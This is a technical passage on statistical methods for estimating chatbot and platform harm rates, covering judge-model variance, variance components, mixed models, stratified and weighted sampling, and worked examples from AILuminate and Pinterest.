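Relabelling the same items with a different person, model or set of instructions shows whether the standard for harm changes. The evaluator should count the label changes in each direction. Twenty changes each way leave the harm rate as it was, while 35 from harmless to harmful and 5 the other way add a net 30 harmful labels. Agreement coefficients, which summarise how often labellers match, can be similar in both cases.

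Even a small change in a judge's instructions can shift the harm rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had six models respond once to each of 400 harmful requests, then had one judge model label the responses under 12 wordings of the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. The rate varied by up to 20.1 points even among wordings with the same structure and description of the judge's role. Copyright requests, a quarter of the test, probably account for most of the variation, since their harm rate moved by 39.6 points and no other category's moved by more than 5.4. Zhang had no reference labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording was most accurate.

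**Regenerating the responses** shows how much the system varies on the same prompts, and is worth doing even if the model always picks the most likely next word. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), models set up this way repeated only 12 to 58% of their responses exactly. Processing requests in different batches changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. This can change one word, after which the rest of the response diverges. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts changed, though changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. If 1% of 2,000 verdicts changed at random, half in each direction, the count of harms would typically move by four or five, about as much as sampling chance moves it at a harm rate of 1%.

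**Redrawing the prompts** shows whether the sampling is working as intended. Two random draws from the same log should differ by about as much as the standard error predicts. A larger difference suggests that the prompts are clustered or that the draws came from different parts of the traffic.

| Result | What it points to | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Same labeller changes labels in both directions | Inconsistent labelling | Collect repeated labels and combine them |
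| A new labeller or wording moves the rate in one direction | Different standards | Clarify the definition, fix the wording, use several labellers |
| Regenerated responses differ, rate scatters around an average | Randomness in the system | More prompts, or more responses per prompt |
| Fresh prompts move the rate more than the interval allows | Clustered or uneven sampling | More sources, strata, or weights |
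| A fixed set of prompts gives a new rate under unchanged labelling | The system changed | Report the change |
| The fixed set is steady but fresh traffic gives a new rate | The traffic changed | Report the change, and compare rates within each type of request |
| Every run is steady but expert labels give another rate | A bias that all rounds share | Correct the rate using reference labels |

### Real changes and shared errors

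Some excess variation comes from real changes in a system's behavior rather than measurement error, and these can happen even when the underlying model stays the same. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, turning on the "thinking" mode of a small Qwen3 model raised its share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% without changing its weights. A new system prompt or filter could also change the rate, and an outside evaluator might never learn of it.

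To detect such changes, the evaluator can send the same fixed set of prompts to the system in every round. The responses from all rounds need to be labelled together in one shuffled batch, or a change in the labelling will look like a change in the system. The set must also contain prompts that sometimes produce harm, because a set on which the system is always safe could miss a deterioration elsewhere.

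A change in traffic can change the harm rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose 10% of prompts concern a risky topic, and the chatbot responds harmfully to 6% of those prompts and 0.5% of the rest. The expected count is 21 harmful responses in 2,000. If a news event raises the topic's share to 25%, the expected count rises to about 38, as in the third round. Averaging away this increase would be a mistake because it is real. Comparing rates within each topic would show that the chatbot has not become more harmful on either kind of prompt.

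A harm rate can also stay the same in every round and still be wrong. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry association MLCommons, measures how often chatbots give unacceptable responses to prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). A group of specialised judge models labels the responses. The developers tuned this group to miss as few harmful responses as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. This known bias probably makes the measured harm rate too high. Repeating the test would not reveal the bias, because every repetition uses the same judges.

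AILuminate bases most of its grades on a chatbot's harm rate divided by that of a reference system. A chatbot gets "Very Good" if its rate is at most half the reference's, and "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times the reference's. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the bias distorts these grades much less because it also affects the reference. However, it doesn't cancel completely. If a chatbot's true rate is 1%, the reference's is 2%, and the judges catch every harm but also flag 3% of harmless responses, the measured rates are about 4.0% and 4.9%. The ratio is then 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the chatbot gets "Good" instead of "Very Good". The top grade, "Excellent", requires an absolute rate of at most 0.1%, so even a perfectly safe chatbot would miss it with that many false positives.

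### Splitting the variance into components

Diagnostic runs show which part of a measurement is unstable. To work out how much each repair would help, the evaluator can estimate variance components, the amounts that each source contributes to the total variance. The method comes from generalizability theory, which education researchers use to study how much a test score depends on the examiner or the task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, applies it to a Chinese language exam marked by people and language models.

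The evaluator first runs a generalizability study, in which every judge labels every item, preferably more than once. The label that judge j gives item i on repetition r (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) is then split as follows:

Yᵢⱼᵣ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + (ab)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ

- μ is the overall harm rate.
- aᵢ is how much more often than average judges flag item i.
- bⱼ is how strict judge j is overall.
- (ab)ᵢⱼ is the item-by-judge interaction, which is judge j's particular reaction to item i.
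- eᵢⱼᵣ is the noise left when the same judge labels the same item again.

The interaction between items and judges is easy to confuse with strictness. Two judges may each flag 20 of 1,000 items but both flag only eight of the same items. They are equally strict, so their harm rates are identical, but the interaction is large.

A decision study then uses the estimated components to predict the variance of the harm rate under other designs. For N items, J judges and R repetitions, it is

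Var = σ²_item/N + σ²_judge/J + σ²_item×judge/(NJ) + σ²_noise/(NJR)

The number of items appears in every term except the second, so adding items reduces the effect of unusual items, judges' idiosyncratic reactions and noise, but not the effect of picking a strict or lenient judge.

In an invented example with a harm rate of 1.1%, the variance components are 0.005 for items, 0.003 for the interaction and 0.003 for noise. In one version, judges also differ in strictness with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the judge component is 0.000025. In the other, judges are equally strict, so the judge component is zero.

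| Items | Judges | Labels | Standard error, judges differ in strictness | Standard error, judges equally strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.55 points | 0.23 points |
| 667 | 3 | 2,001 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 6,000 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

When judges differ in strictness, having one judge label ten times as many items barely helps. Spreading the original 2,000 labels over three judges helps more. If the judges are equally strict, it is best to have one judge label as many items as possible. Differences in strictness account for only about 0.2% of the variance of a single label but 82% of the variance of the harm rate in the first row, so a table of single-label variance shares can make a serious problem look negligible.

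The terms that belong in the formula depend on the question. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the things being compared, from absolute error, which also includes anything that moves all scores up or down. If the same judges label responses from two chatbots, the judges' overall strictness largely cancels out of the difference between the chatbots' harm rates, but it still matters when the evaluator checks one chatbot's harm rate against a fixed limit.

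### A worked case: 141 items from AILuminate

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this method to harm labels. Messing collected responses from four chatbots to 36 AILuminate prompts, three from each category, and dropped three refusals, leaving 141 items. Three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled each item using five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repetitions of every combination. This produced 360 labels per item, or 50,760 in all, and cost about $12.

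The judges rated about 94% of responses safe and agreed on most items. But the item-by-judge interaction still made up 43.9% of the total variance, because the judges disagreed about which borderline responses were unsafe. Noise accounted for about 28% and differences between items in the same category for about 18%. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. With any one judge removed, the interaction still made up 33% to 45% of the variance, so no single judge was responsible for it.

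The small effect of wording seems to conflict with Zhang's result. One likely reason is that a language model wrote Messing's alternative wordings as close paraphrases, and Messing treats the estimated effect as a lower bound. Zhang also included many copyright requests, on which reasonable judges can differ. Evaluators should therefore test different wordings on their own items before deciding that wording doesn't matter.

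Better judges may not remove the disagreement either. Messing repeated the analysis on 24 items with different sets of judges. The interaction was 23.8% of the variance for the original three judges, 28.3% for three open-weight models, and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With only 24 items, a few contested responses could produce much of this gap, but the result does not support the idea that stronger models converge on the same labels.

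#### Intervals that ignore the choice of judge

Most evaluations use one judge, one wording and one temperature, and calculate the standard error from the differences between items. Messing tested this approach by treating each of the 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature as a separate evaluation. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the average over all combinations only 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included the other variance components. On average, the ordinary standard errors were 43% smaller than the corrected ones.

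All 45 evaluations used the same 141 items, so these figures show whether an interval is wide enough to cover the variation from changing the judge, wording or temperature. A new sample of prompts would add more error, and these figures do not measure coverage in that case.

Collecting more items can make the problem worse, because the interval shrinks around a rate that still depends on the judge. In one of Messing's simulations, coverage of the ordinary interval fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Messing set the effects of judge, wording and temperature to similar sizes to make the pattern easy to see, so the fall in coverage is more informative than the exact numbers.

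#### Why more items still help most

Disagreement between judges is the largest component of the variance, but Messing's decision study projects that doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the harm rate by 38.7%, more than any other single change. Adding items averages out the differences between items and also the item-judge interaction, because the interaction is specific to each pair of item and judge. Adding judges does not reduce the differences between items. If every source of variance shrank with more items, doubling them would cut the variance by 50%, so about 23% of it must come from sources that do not.

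This projection starts from a design that already has three judges. Using only one would raise the variance by 106%. By the same formula, going from three judges to six would cut the variance by about 27%, which is less than doubling the items would cut it. But for an evaluator with only one judge, adding a second would cut it by about 39%. It is therefore more practical to add a second or third judge first and then spend the rest of the budget on items.

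Labelling the same 141 items with three judges and three wordings, instead of the usual one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Messing's full design, at 120 times the cost, would reduce it by only another 3%, so repeating identical requests many times is mostly a waste of money. These projections cover only precision, and averaging the judges would not remove a bias they share.

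#### Why the shares change under a logistic model

The shares above come from a linear model, which treats the labels 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers. Messing also fitted a logistic model, which works with the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a judge gives a particular label. The shares are very different:

| Source | Linear model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-judge interaction | 44.2% | 87.0% |
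| Noise | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Items within a category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Item-by-wording interaction | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Differences between categories | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Other | 1.2% | 1.2% |

(The first figure is 44.2% instead of 43.9% because the table leaves out the effects of judge and temperature that Messing treats as fixed.)

Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 100%. A rise from 1% to 3% is a change of 1.1 in log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 52% is a change of only 0.08. The same disagreement in percentage points therefore looks much larger for rarely flagged items. The logistic model also fixes the noise variance at π²/3, about 3.3, by convention, so the noise's share of the total variance falls as the other components grow. An interaction this much larger than the noise means that one judge will usually flag a borderline item nearly every time while another almost never does.

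The linear variance components are more convenient for planning sample sizes because a harm rate is an average of probabilities, not of log-odds. They still depend on how common the harm is, so shares of variance measured at a harm rate of 6% should not be applied to a system whose rate is 0.5%.

#### Running a pilot

Messing suggests starting with a small pilot of 30 items, two wordings and three repetitions. This takes 180 labels, costs less than a dollar and is enough to identify the largest variance component. Three wordings and five repetitions give usable estimates, and at least two judges need to label some of the items to measure disagreement between judges. In Messing's test on ratings of political ideology, estimates from a 30-item subset ranked the components correctly but underestimated the variance by up to 25.5%.

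A pilot of 30 randomly chosen items is too small for rare harms. At a harm rate of 1%, it has a 74% chance of containing no harmful item, and agreement between judges on 30 harmless responses reveals little about how they handle difficult ones. The evaluator should deliberately include suspicious items in the pilot, then weight the results to match the real mix of items before making projections.

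### When one judge compares several systems

Messing's advice to add items works because judges' reactions to different items tend to cancel out. They don't cancel out if a judge reacts consistently to one system. For example, if a judge treats refusals that include background information as harmful, and one chatbot writes all its refusals that way, the judge will repeat the error on every additional prompt the chatbot refuses.

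Anand studied this problem by treating the system, not the item, as the thing being measured. Nine judges scored 42 systems on several well-known tests of response quality, repeating each score three times. The important component is the system-by-judge interaction, σ²_sj, because its contribution to the error is σ²_sj/J and does not depend on the number of items. With one judge, the reliability of the comparison can never exceed

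σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

where σ²_s is the variance of the true differences between systems. Reliability here means the share of the variance in systems' average scores that reflects real differences, and 0.8 is a common minimum. On MT-Bench, a test with 80 questions, the ceiling was 0.60 for the full set of judges and 0.80 for the six current ones. Just below the ceiling, extra items become a very expensive substitute for a second judge. To reach a reliability of 0.75, Anand needed 77 items with one judge but only 30 with two.

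The ceiling depends on how the judges work as well as who they are. When they chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one from 0 to 5, the ceiling rose to 0.986 and one judge was enough. Anand measured quality, so the numbers don't transfer to harm rates, although the structure does. Messing could not detect that structure because the analysis did not separate the chatbots from the items. Before ranking chatbots by harm rate, an evaluator should have a second judge label a sample from each chatbot and check whether the difference between the judges is the same for every chatbot.

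### Mixed and hierarchical models

The usual tool for estimating variance components is a mixed model. It combines fixed effects, for choices the evaluator wants to compare directly, with random effects, for things that stand in for a larger population. For harm labels, a simple version is

log-odds(pᵢⱼ) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the chance that annotator j flags item i, and the aᵢ and bⱼ are random draws from normal distributions whose variances the model estimates. Because it estimates both at once, the model can separate a batch of bad responses from a strict annotator, provided different annotators label some of the same items. If one annotator labelled all of round three and nobody else did, no model can tell the two apart.

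Whether to treat a factor as fixed or random depends partly on how many levels it has. Thirty annotators from a large pool can reasonably be treated as random, but three judge models provide too little information about how much judges vary in general. Messing treats the judges' overall strictness as fixed and reports it separately, so the standard error does not include the uncertainty from choosing an entirely different judge. Messing's simulations also show that intervals can have only 80 to 90% coverage when a random factor has about three levels, and that a bootstrap based on the fitted model corrects this.

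The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends mixed models for AI evaluation in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. For harm rates, this is the difference between the rate on a fixed list of prompts and the rate in the super-population the list was drawn from. An ordinary standard error is too large when the target is the rate on the fixed list. In data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, Keller and colleagues found that mixed models gave similar estimates to simple averages but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.

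The narrower intervals rely on additional assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulty. This is a particular concern for rare harms, because a chatbot may be almost perfectly safe on most prompts and fail constantly on a few, a pattern that a normal distribution describes badly. A sensible check is to compare the fitted model's predictions with the data, for example the number of prompts on which all ten responses were harmful.

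Mixed models can also show how much of the variation in a score comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of AI models averaged about 83%. On one task, the models were consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the other, they were less consistent on each question, but their performance varied less between questions. Two chatbots with the same harm rate can differ in the same way, which affects whether to collect more prompts or more responses per prompt.

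HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits such models using Bayesian methods (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for data with several levels, such as responses within prompts within categories, and for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. It uses partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each group towards the average of all groups, most strongly where data are scarce. If an evaluator has only 15 self-harm prompts and none produced harm, the model would use the rates in other categories to arrive at a small positive estimate with a wide interval, rather than zero. Partial pooling can also understate the rate in a category with few items and an exceptionally high harm rate, so the evaluator should report the raw counts as well.

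The overall figure from a hierarchical model needs careful interpretation. In Luettgau and colleagues' example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average across all questions is about 78%, because most of them were about reasoning. HiBayES gives an overall score of about 65%, halfway between the two, which Luettgau and colleagues consider more natural. That makes sense if coding and reasoning matter equally. But if 95% of a chatbot's traffic is harmless small talk, giving it the same weight as requests about weapons would badly overstate the harm rate in ordinary use. To get that rate, the evaluator has to multiply the model's estimate for each category by the category's share of traffic and add up the results.

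## Drawing a sample that contains enough harmful cases

An evaluator who knows each category's share of traffic can label a larger fraction of some categories than others, then weight the results by traffic share to correct for the imbalance. This helps most when a harm is rare. Suppose 0.498% of a chatbot's conversations are harmful and the evaluator labels 1,000 conversations chosen at random. The sample will contain about five harmful conversations on average, but about one sample in eight will contain two or fewer, and about one in eight will contain eight or more.

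### Oversampling and weighting back

Suppose the log holds 100,000 conversations and a classifier flags 2,000 of them, or 2%. Harm occurs in 20% of the flagged conversations and 0.1% of the rest, so the overall rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.498%. The evaluator treats the flagged and unflagged conversations as two strata and labels 500 random conversations from each. About 100 of these 1,000 conversations will be harmful, compared with about five in a simple random sample of the same size. However, the raw share of harmful conversations in the stratified sample is 10%, about twenty times the true rate.

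Sampling weights correct this. A flagged conversation had a 500 in 2,000 chance of selection, so it stands for 4 conversations in the log. An unflagged one stands for 196. The evaluator adds up the weights of the harmful conversations and divides by 100,000. This is the same as multiplying the harm rate found in each stratum, pₕ, by the stratum's share of the log, Wₕ, and adding the results:

θ̂ = Σ Wₕpₕ

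The evaluator uses the classifier only to decide how to sample, so a bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove this for any strata and any split of the labels, provided the evaluator samples at random within each stratum and labels at least one item in each. Counting every flagged item as harmful would give a rate of 2%, four times the true rate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warn that harm rates based only on a classifier's output are biased in this way.

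Strata can also be based on context. Meta, which publishes harm rates for Facebook and Instagram, says in *Prevalence* that if people saw more violations in Groups than in the main feed, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate.

Weighting back works only if the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand people from their past conversations, started with 1,227 user messages drawn without regard to whether answering them required memory, and only 40 did. The researchers then searched 11,581 other messages and found 364 more usable cases. They use these extra cases to compare systems, but use only the first group to calculate rates that describe the traffic.

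### Splitting the labels between strata

The variance of the weighted estimate is

Var = Σ Wₕ²Sₕ² / nₕ

where nₕ is the number of labels in stratum h and Sₕ is the standard deviation of the labels there, √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). One more label in a stratum lowers the variance by about Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ². If this saving is larger in one stratum than in another, the evaluator should move a label there. At the best split the savings are equal, which means that nₕ is proportional to WₕSₕ:

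nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / Σ WₖSₖ

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the example, S is 0.4 for flagged conversations and about 0.032 for unflagged ones. S is about 13 times smaller for unflagged conversations, but there are 49 times as many of them, so they get nearly four times as many labels.

| Flagged / unflagged labels | Harmful conversations expected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 5 | 0.22 points |
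| 20 / 980 (in proportion to size) | 5 | 0.20 |
| 205 / 795 (best split) | 42 | 0.12 |
| 500 / 500 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 900 / 100 | 180 | 0.31 |

The 900/100 split finds the most harmful conversations but gives the worst estimate. Flagged conversations are so few overall that measuring their harm rate more precisely barely improves the estimate, while a single harmful conversation among the 100 unflagged ones would add almost a percentage point to it. Under the best split, each harmful unflagged conversation adds 0.12 points and each harmful flagged one adds 0.01. A simple random sample would need about 3,260 labels to match the best split's precision.

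The split doesn't have to be exact, which helps because the evaluator has to guess the harm rates in advance. Any number of flagged labels between 100 and 300 gives a standard error of about 0.13 points or less. Guessing 0.3% for the unflagged conversations, three times the true rate, raises the standard error only to 0.13 points. But an evaluator who guesses zero will label no unflagged conversations and miss a fifth of the harm.

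The interval needs more care than the split because, even with 795 unflagged labels, there is a 45% chance of finding no harm among them. The variance formula then treats the unflagged rate as exactly zero. If 41 of the 205 flagged conversations are harmful, the normal interval runs from 0.29% to 0.51%, which is much too narrow. A safer method starts with a Wilson interval for each stratum. To find the upper end, the evaluator multiplies the distance between each stratum's observed rate and its upper Wilson limit by Wₕ. The square root of the sum of the squares of these weighted distances is then added to the overall estimate. The lower end is found the same way, using the lower limits and subtracting. The resulting interval is 0.30% to 0.89%.

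#### Letting a model choose the split

Some evaluators use a model's confidence to estimate Sₕ. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. Allocating labels this way cut the squared error by 49.5% for one system and raised it by 71.7% for another, compared with allocating them in proportion to stratum size. For the second system, the model scored every answer in the top stratum as almost certainly supported by the evidence, so that stratum got 5 labels instead of 25, but 23% of those answers lacked support. Making the model's scores more confident increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

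Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional split, which suits outcomes as common as theirs. For the rare harm in the example, it barely improves on a simple random sample. Liu, Liu and colleagues instead add 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation so that strata that look safe still get labels. That offset is too large for a rare harm, because a flagged conversation would be only 1.5 times as likely to enter the sample as an unflagged one, compared with about 13 times under the best split. An offset of 0.02 would keep the unflagged stratum from getting too few labels, with almost no loss of precision.

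The evaluator can also learn the split from a pilot, or keep updating it as labels arrive, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes. Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate can cause bias. If a pilot happens to find no harm in a stratum, the rule assigns few further labels there, so the estimate for that stratum stays low. If it finds a lot, the rule assigns more labels, which tend to bring the high estimate back down. For a rare harm, the overall estimate therefore tends to be too low. In tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, 95% intervals that pooled pilot and later labels contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The evaluator can avoid the bias by using the pilot only to choose the split, or by calculating separate estimates from the pilot and the main sample and averaging them with weights fixed in advance.

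### Parts of the population that the sample cannot reach

The sampling frame is the list an evaluator draws from. Weights can correct for items that had a small chance of selection, but not for items left out of the frame. Meta's frame covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and it leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Suppose a frame covers exactly 90% of views and 0.2% of those are harmful. The overall rate is 0.18% if the missing views are all harmless and 0.28% if harm is five times as common among them. Labeling more items from inside the frame would not narrow that range, but labeling even a few hundred from outside it would.

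A sampling frame can also contain users who don't represent the population of interest. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) studied abuse of chatbots in 777,453 conversations, mostly from a site where people test language models against each other. Depending on the model, 0.20% to 7.03% of opening messages contained harassment, before the model had replied. They attribute most of the variation between models to the users each one attracts, and caution that rates from such a site do not describe ordinary use.

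Automatic screening can unintentionally shrink the sampling frame. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to screen 1.5 million conversations with Claude, then a larger model to rate those that passed for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In a validation test, the screener kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The larger model never rated the rest, so the published rates, such as 0.076% for severe potential to distort beliefs, are probably a little low. Rating a random sample of the rejected conversations would show by how much.

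### Why flags and user reports cannot give a rate

In the worked example, an evaluator who labelled all 2,000 flagged conversations would find 400 harmful ones and miss the other 98. The 400 would establish that at least 0.4% of conversations are harmful, but not how many more there were. If the count rose to 450 the next month, it could mean that harm had become more common or that the classifier had become more sensitive. Meta's post *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) makes a similar point about the share of removed hate speech that the company found before users reported it. That share had passed 97%, but according to the post it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

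An audit of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, shows how much a failure rate depends on its denominator. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to screen 20,000 conversations, and it flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-harm risk. In three of these, clinicians confirmed a risk of self-harm and found that Ash had not provided crisis resources. The reported failure rate of 0.38% is the share of flagged conversations. The three failures are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations, but this is a minimum because the judge may have missed others.

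Clinicians also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations to cover the unflagged ones. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash provided crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, failures occur in less than 0.5% of all conversations. But six cases are too few to show how reliably Ash responds to people at risk, since zero failures in six is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

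Missed cases can outnumber the ones a detector finds. In Zeng and colleagues' study, two detectors together flagged about 5% of user messages as abusive or otherwise improper. One of the researchers then read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four missed cases, or 14%. The 29 messages came from one part of the dataset, so the estimate is very rough. If it were right, there would be more than twice as many missed cases as flagged messages.

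Another problem with user reports is that people choose whether to report. Dobi and colleagues note that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it, and that Pinterest's harm rates correlate only weakly with confirmed reports. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so searching thumbs-down ratings would be a poor way to find them. They also found that such conversations became a larger share of rated conversations over a year, but could not rule out a change in which users gave feedback.

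### Pinterest's daily measurements

Stratified sampling gives every item in a group the same chance of selection. Pinterest, which measures its harm rate as a share of views, instead gives each piece of content its own selection probability.

**Setting the weights.** Dobi and colleagues give each piece of content j the weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Cⱼ is the number of views that day, sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the weight above zero. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the weight. Pinterest sets both to 1, so a piece with twice the views or twice the risk score is about twice as likely to enter the sample. With γ at 0, the weight depends only on views. The chance pⱼ of choosing a piece on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

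The system can face tens of millions of pieces of content a day. For each piece j, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U)/wⱼ, where wⱼ is the piece's sampling weight. It keeps the m pieces with the smallest results, where m is the day's label budget. This takes a single pass through the data and doesn't require holding the whole list in memory. A language model then labels the sample.

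**Estimating the rate.** The Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator divides each draw's contribution by its chance of selection:

θ̂ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ/pᵢ)

As before, Yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Because pᵢ is roughly proportional to views times risk, the views cancel out and each draw is weighted by the inverse of its risk score. Suppose a sample of 500 has 100 pieces with a score of 0.5, 30 of which break the policy, and 400 with a score of 0.05, one of which does. Each high-risk piece has a weight of 2 and each low-risk piece a weight of 20. The estimate is (30 × 2 + 1 × 20) / (100 × 2 + 400 × 20) = 80/8,200, or 0.98%, although 6.2% of the sample breaks the policy.

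**Calculating the variance.** For each draw, the system calculates a residual, eᵢ = Cᵢ(Yᵢ − θ̂)/pᵢ, which is large when a heavily weighted piece breaks the policy. The variance is approximately

Var(θ̂) = Σ (eᵢ − ē)² / (m(m − 1)X̂²)

where ē is the average residual and X̂ is the average of Cᵢ/pᵢ. In the example, the standard error is 0.28 points, compared with 0.44 for 500 views chosen at random. The formula is for draws with replacement, in which the same piece can come up twice. Pinterest's method draws without replacement, which usually makes the variance slightly lower.

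**Checking the weights.** Pinterest also calculates Kish's effective sample size, which falls as the weights become more uneven:

ESS = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ², with aᵢ = Cᵢ/pᵢ

Kish's effective sample size for the 500 draws is 419. This figure can be misleading because it reflects the precision lost to uneven weights but not the precision gained by finding more violations. The 500 draws give the same standard error as about 1,240 random ones. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, adding risk scores to the weights cut Kish's figure to 43% of the sample size but made the confidence interval 46% narrower. A sudden drop in Kish's figure is a useful warning about the weights, but the variance formula is a better guide to precision. Pinterest monitors both Kish's figure and the number of violations in the sample.

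One labelled sample can be used to estimate harm rates for many subgroups. For each piece of content it samples, Pinterest records views by country, part of the app and content age. To get the rate for one country, the evaluator replaces total views with views from that country in both sums. This needs no new labels, but a small country may have only a handful of violations in the sample, and so a very wide interval. According to *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), Pinterest also uses the daily sample to calibrate harm estimates in its product experiments, again without extra labelling.

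#### What the system can detect

Over a year of daily use, sampling by risk scores as well as views, rather than by views alone, raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The number of labels needed probably fell by smaller factors. In the simulation, the share of violations rose about fourfold, from 0.5% to 1.9%, but the interval narrowed only as much as it would have with about 3.4 times as many labels.

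Pinterest labels about 50,000 pieces a day in policy area A, 100,000 in B and 10,000 in C. With these budgets, it has an 80% chance of detecting relative changes of 6.0%, 6.5% and 5.0% respectively. The comparison is between two seven-day averages, and the smallest detectable change is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/7) × σ

where σ is the standard error of one day's estimate. This equals about 0.76 times the half-width of a daily 95% interval. To detect a 5% change in area C, the daily half-width would have to be about 6.5% of the rate, which takes roughly 900 violations among the 10,000 labels. A budget of that size would not be nearly enough for a harm that affects one view in 100,000.

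The formula also assumes that errors on different days are independent. If the errors on any two days of the week had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the weekly average would be 2.8 times as large. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a best case and check it against past data.

#### When more labels do not help

Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, label quality and changes in topic mix contribute more to daily swings in the harm rate than sampling error does. This limits the value of a bigger sample. They don't publish a breakdown, but suppose sampling error has a standard deviation of 4% of the harm rate, and labelling and topic mix together have one of 8%. The total standard deviation is √(4² + 8²), or 8.9%. Doubling the number of labels reduces it only to 8.5%.

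When labelling is the problem, Pinterest improves the judge model's instructions and has people check selected labels. If an alert suggests that a rate has changed, the system relabels the same sample, and experts review the violations with the most influence on the estimate before anyone accepts the change as real. This is an efficient way to catch the false positives that inflate the estimate most. But reviewing violations alone can only lower the rate, so the evaluator should also have experts check a random sample of the pieces labelled harmless. Pinterest tracks topic mix separately.

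### How weighted samples go wrong

**A few items dominate the estimate.** In the example of 500 draws, the one low-risk violation accounts for a quarter of the estimated harm. Without it, the rate would be 0.73% instead of 0.98%. The problem gets worse as sampling depends more on risk scores. When Dobi and colleagues raised γ from 1 to 4 in their simulation, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the confidence interval became 2.9 times wider because a few very large weights largely determined the result. They recommend using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

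Liu, Liu and colleagues had similar trouble when they used a smaller model's uncertainty to set each test question's chance of selection. The smaller model was often confident about questions that the larger model found hard, so those questions had small chances of selection and very large weights. The method did no better than simple random sampling. When they sorted the questions into five strata instead, the squared error fell by up to 28%. Capping the largest weights is another common remedy, but it biases the estimated harm rate downwards if the capped items are violations that the risk model missed.

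**New content may not have a risk score yet.** If the system gives it a sampling weight of zero, it can't be selected, and the measured harm rate will miss any new harmful content spreading that day. Pinterest gives unscored content the day's median score. New content can then be sampled, but a new type of harmful content will have a low chance of selection and a large weight in the estimate. If unscored items are common, it is safer to put them in their own stratum with a guaranteed number of labels.

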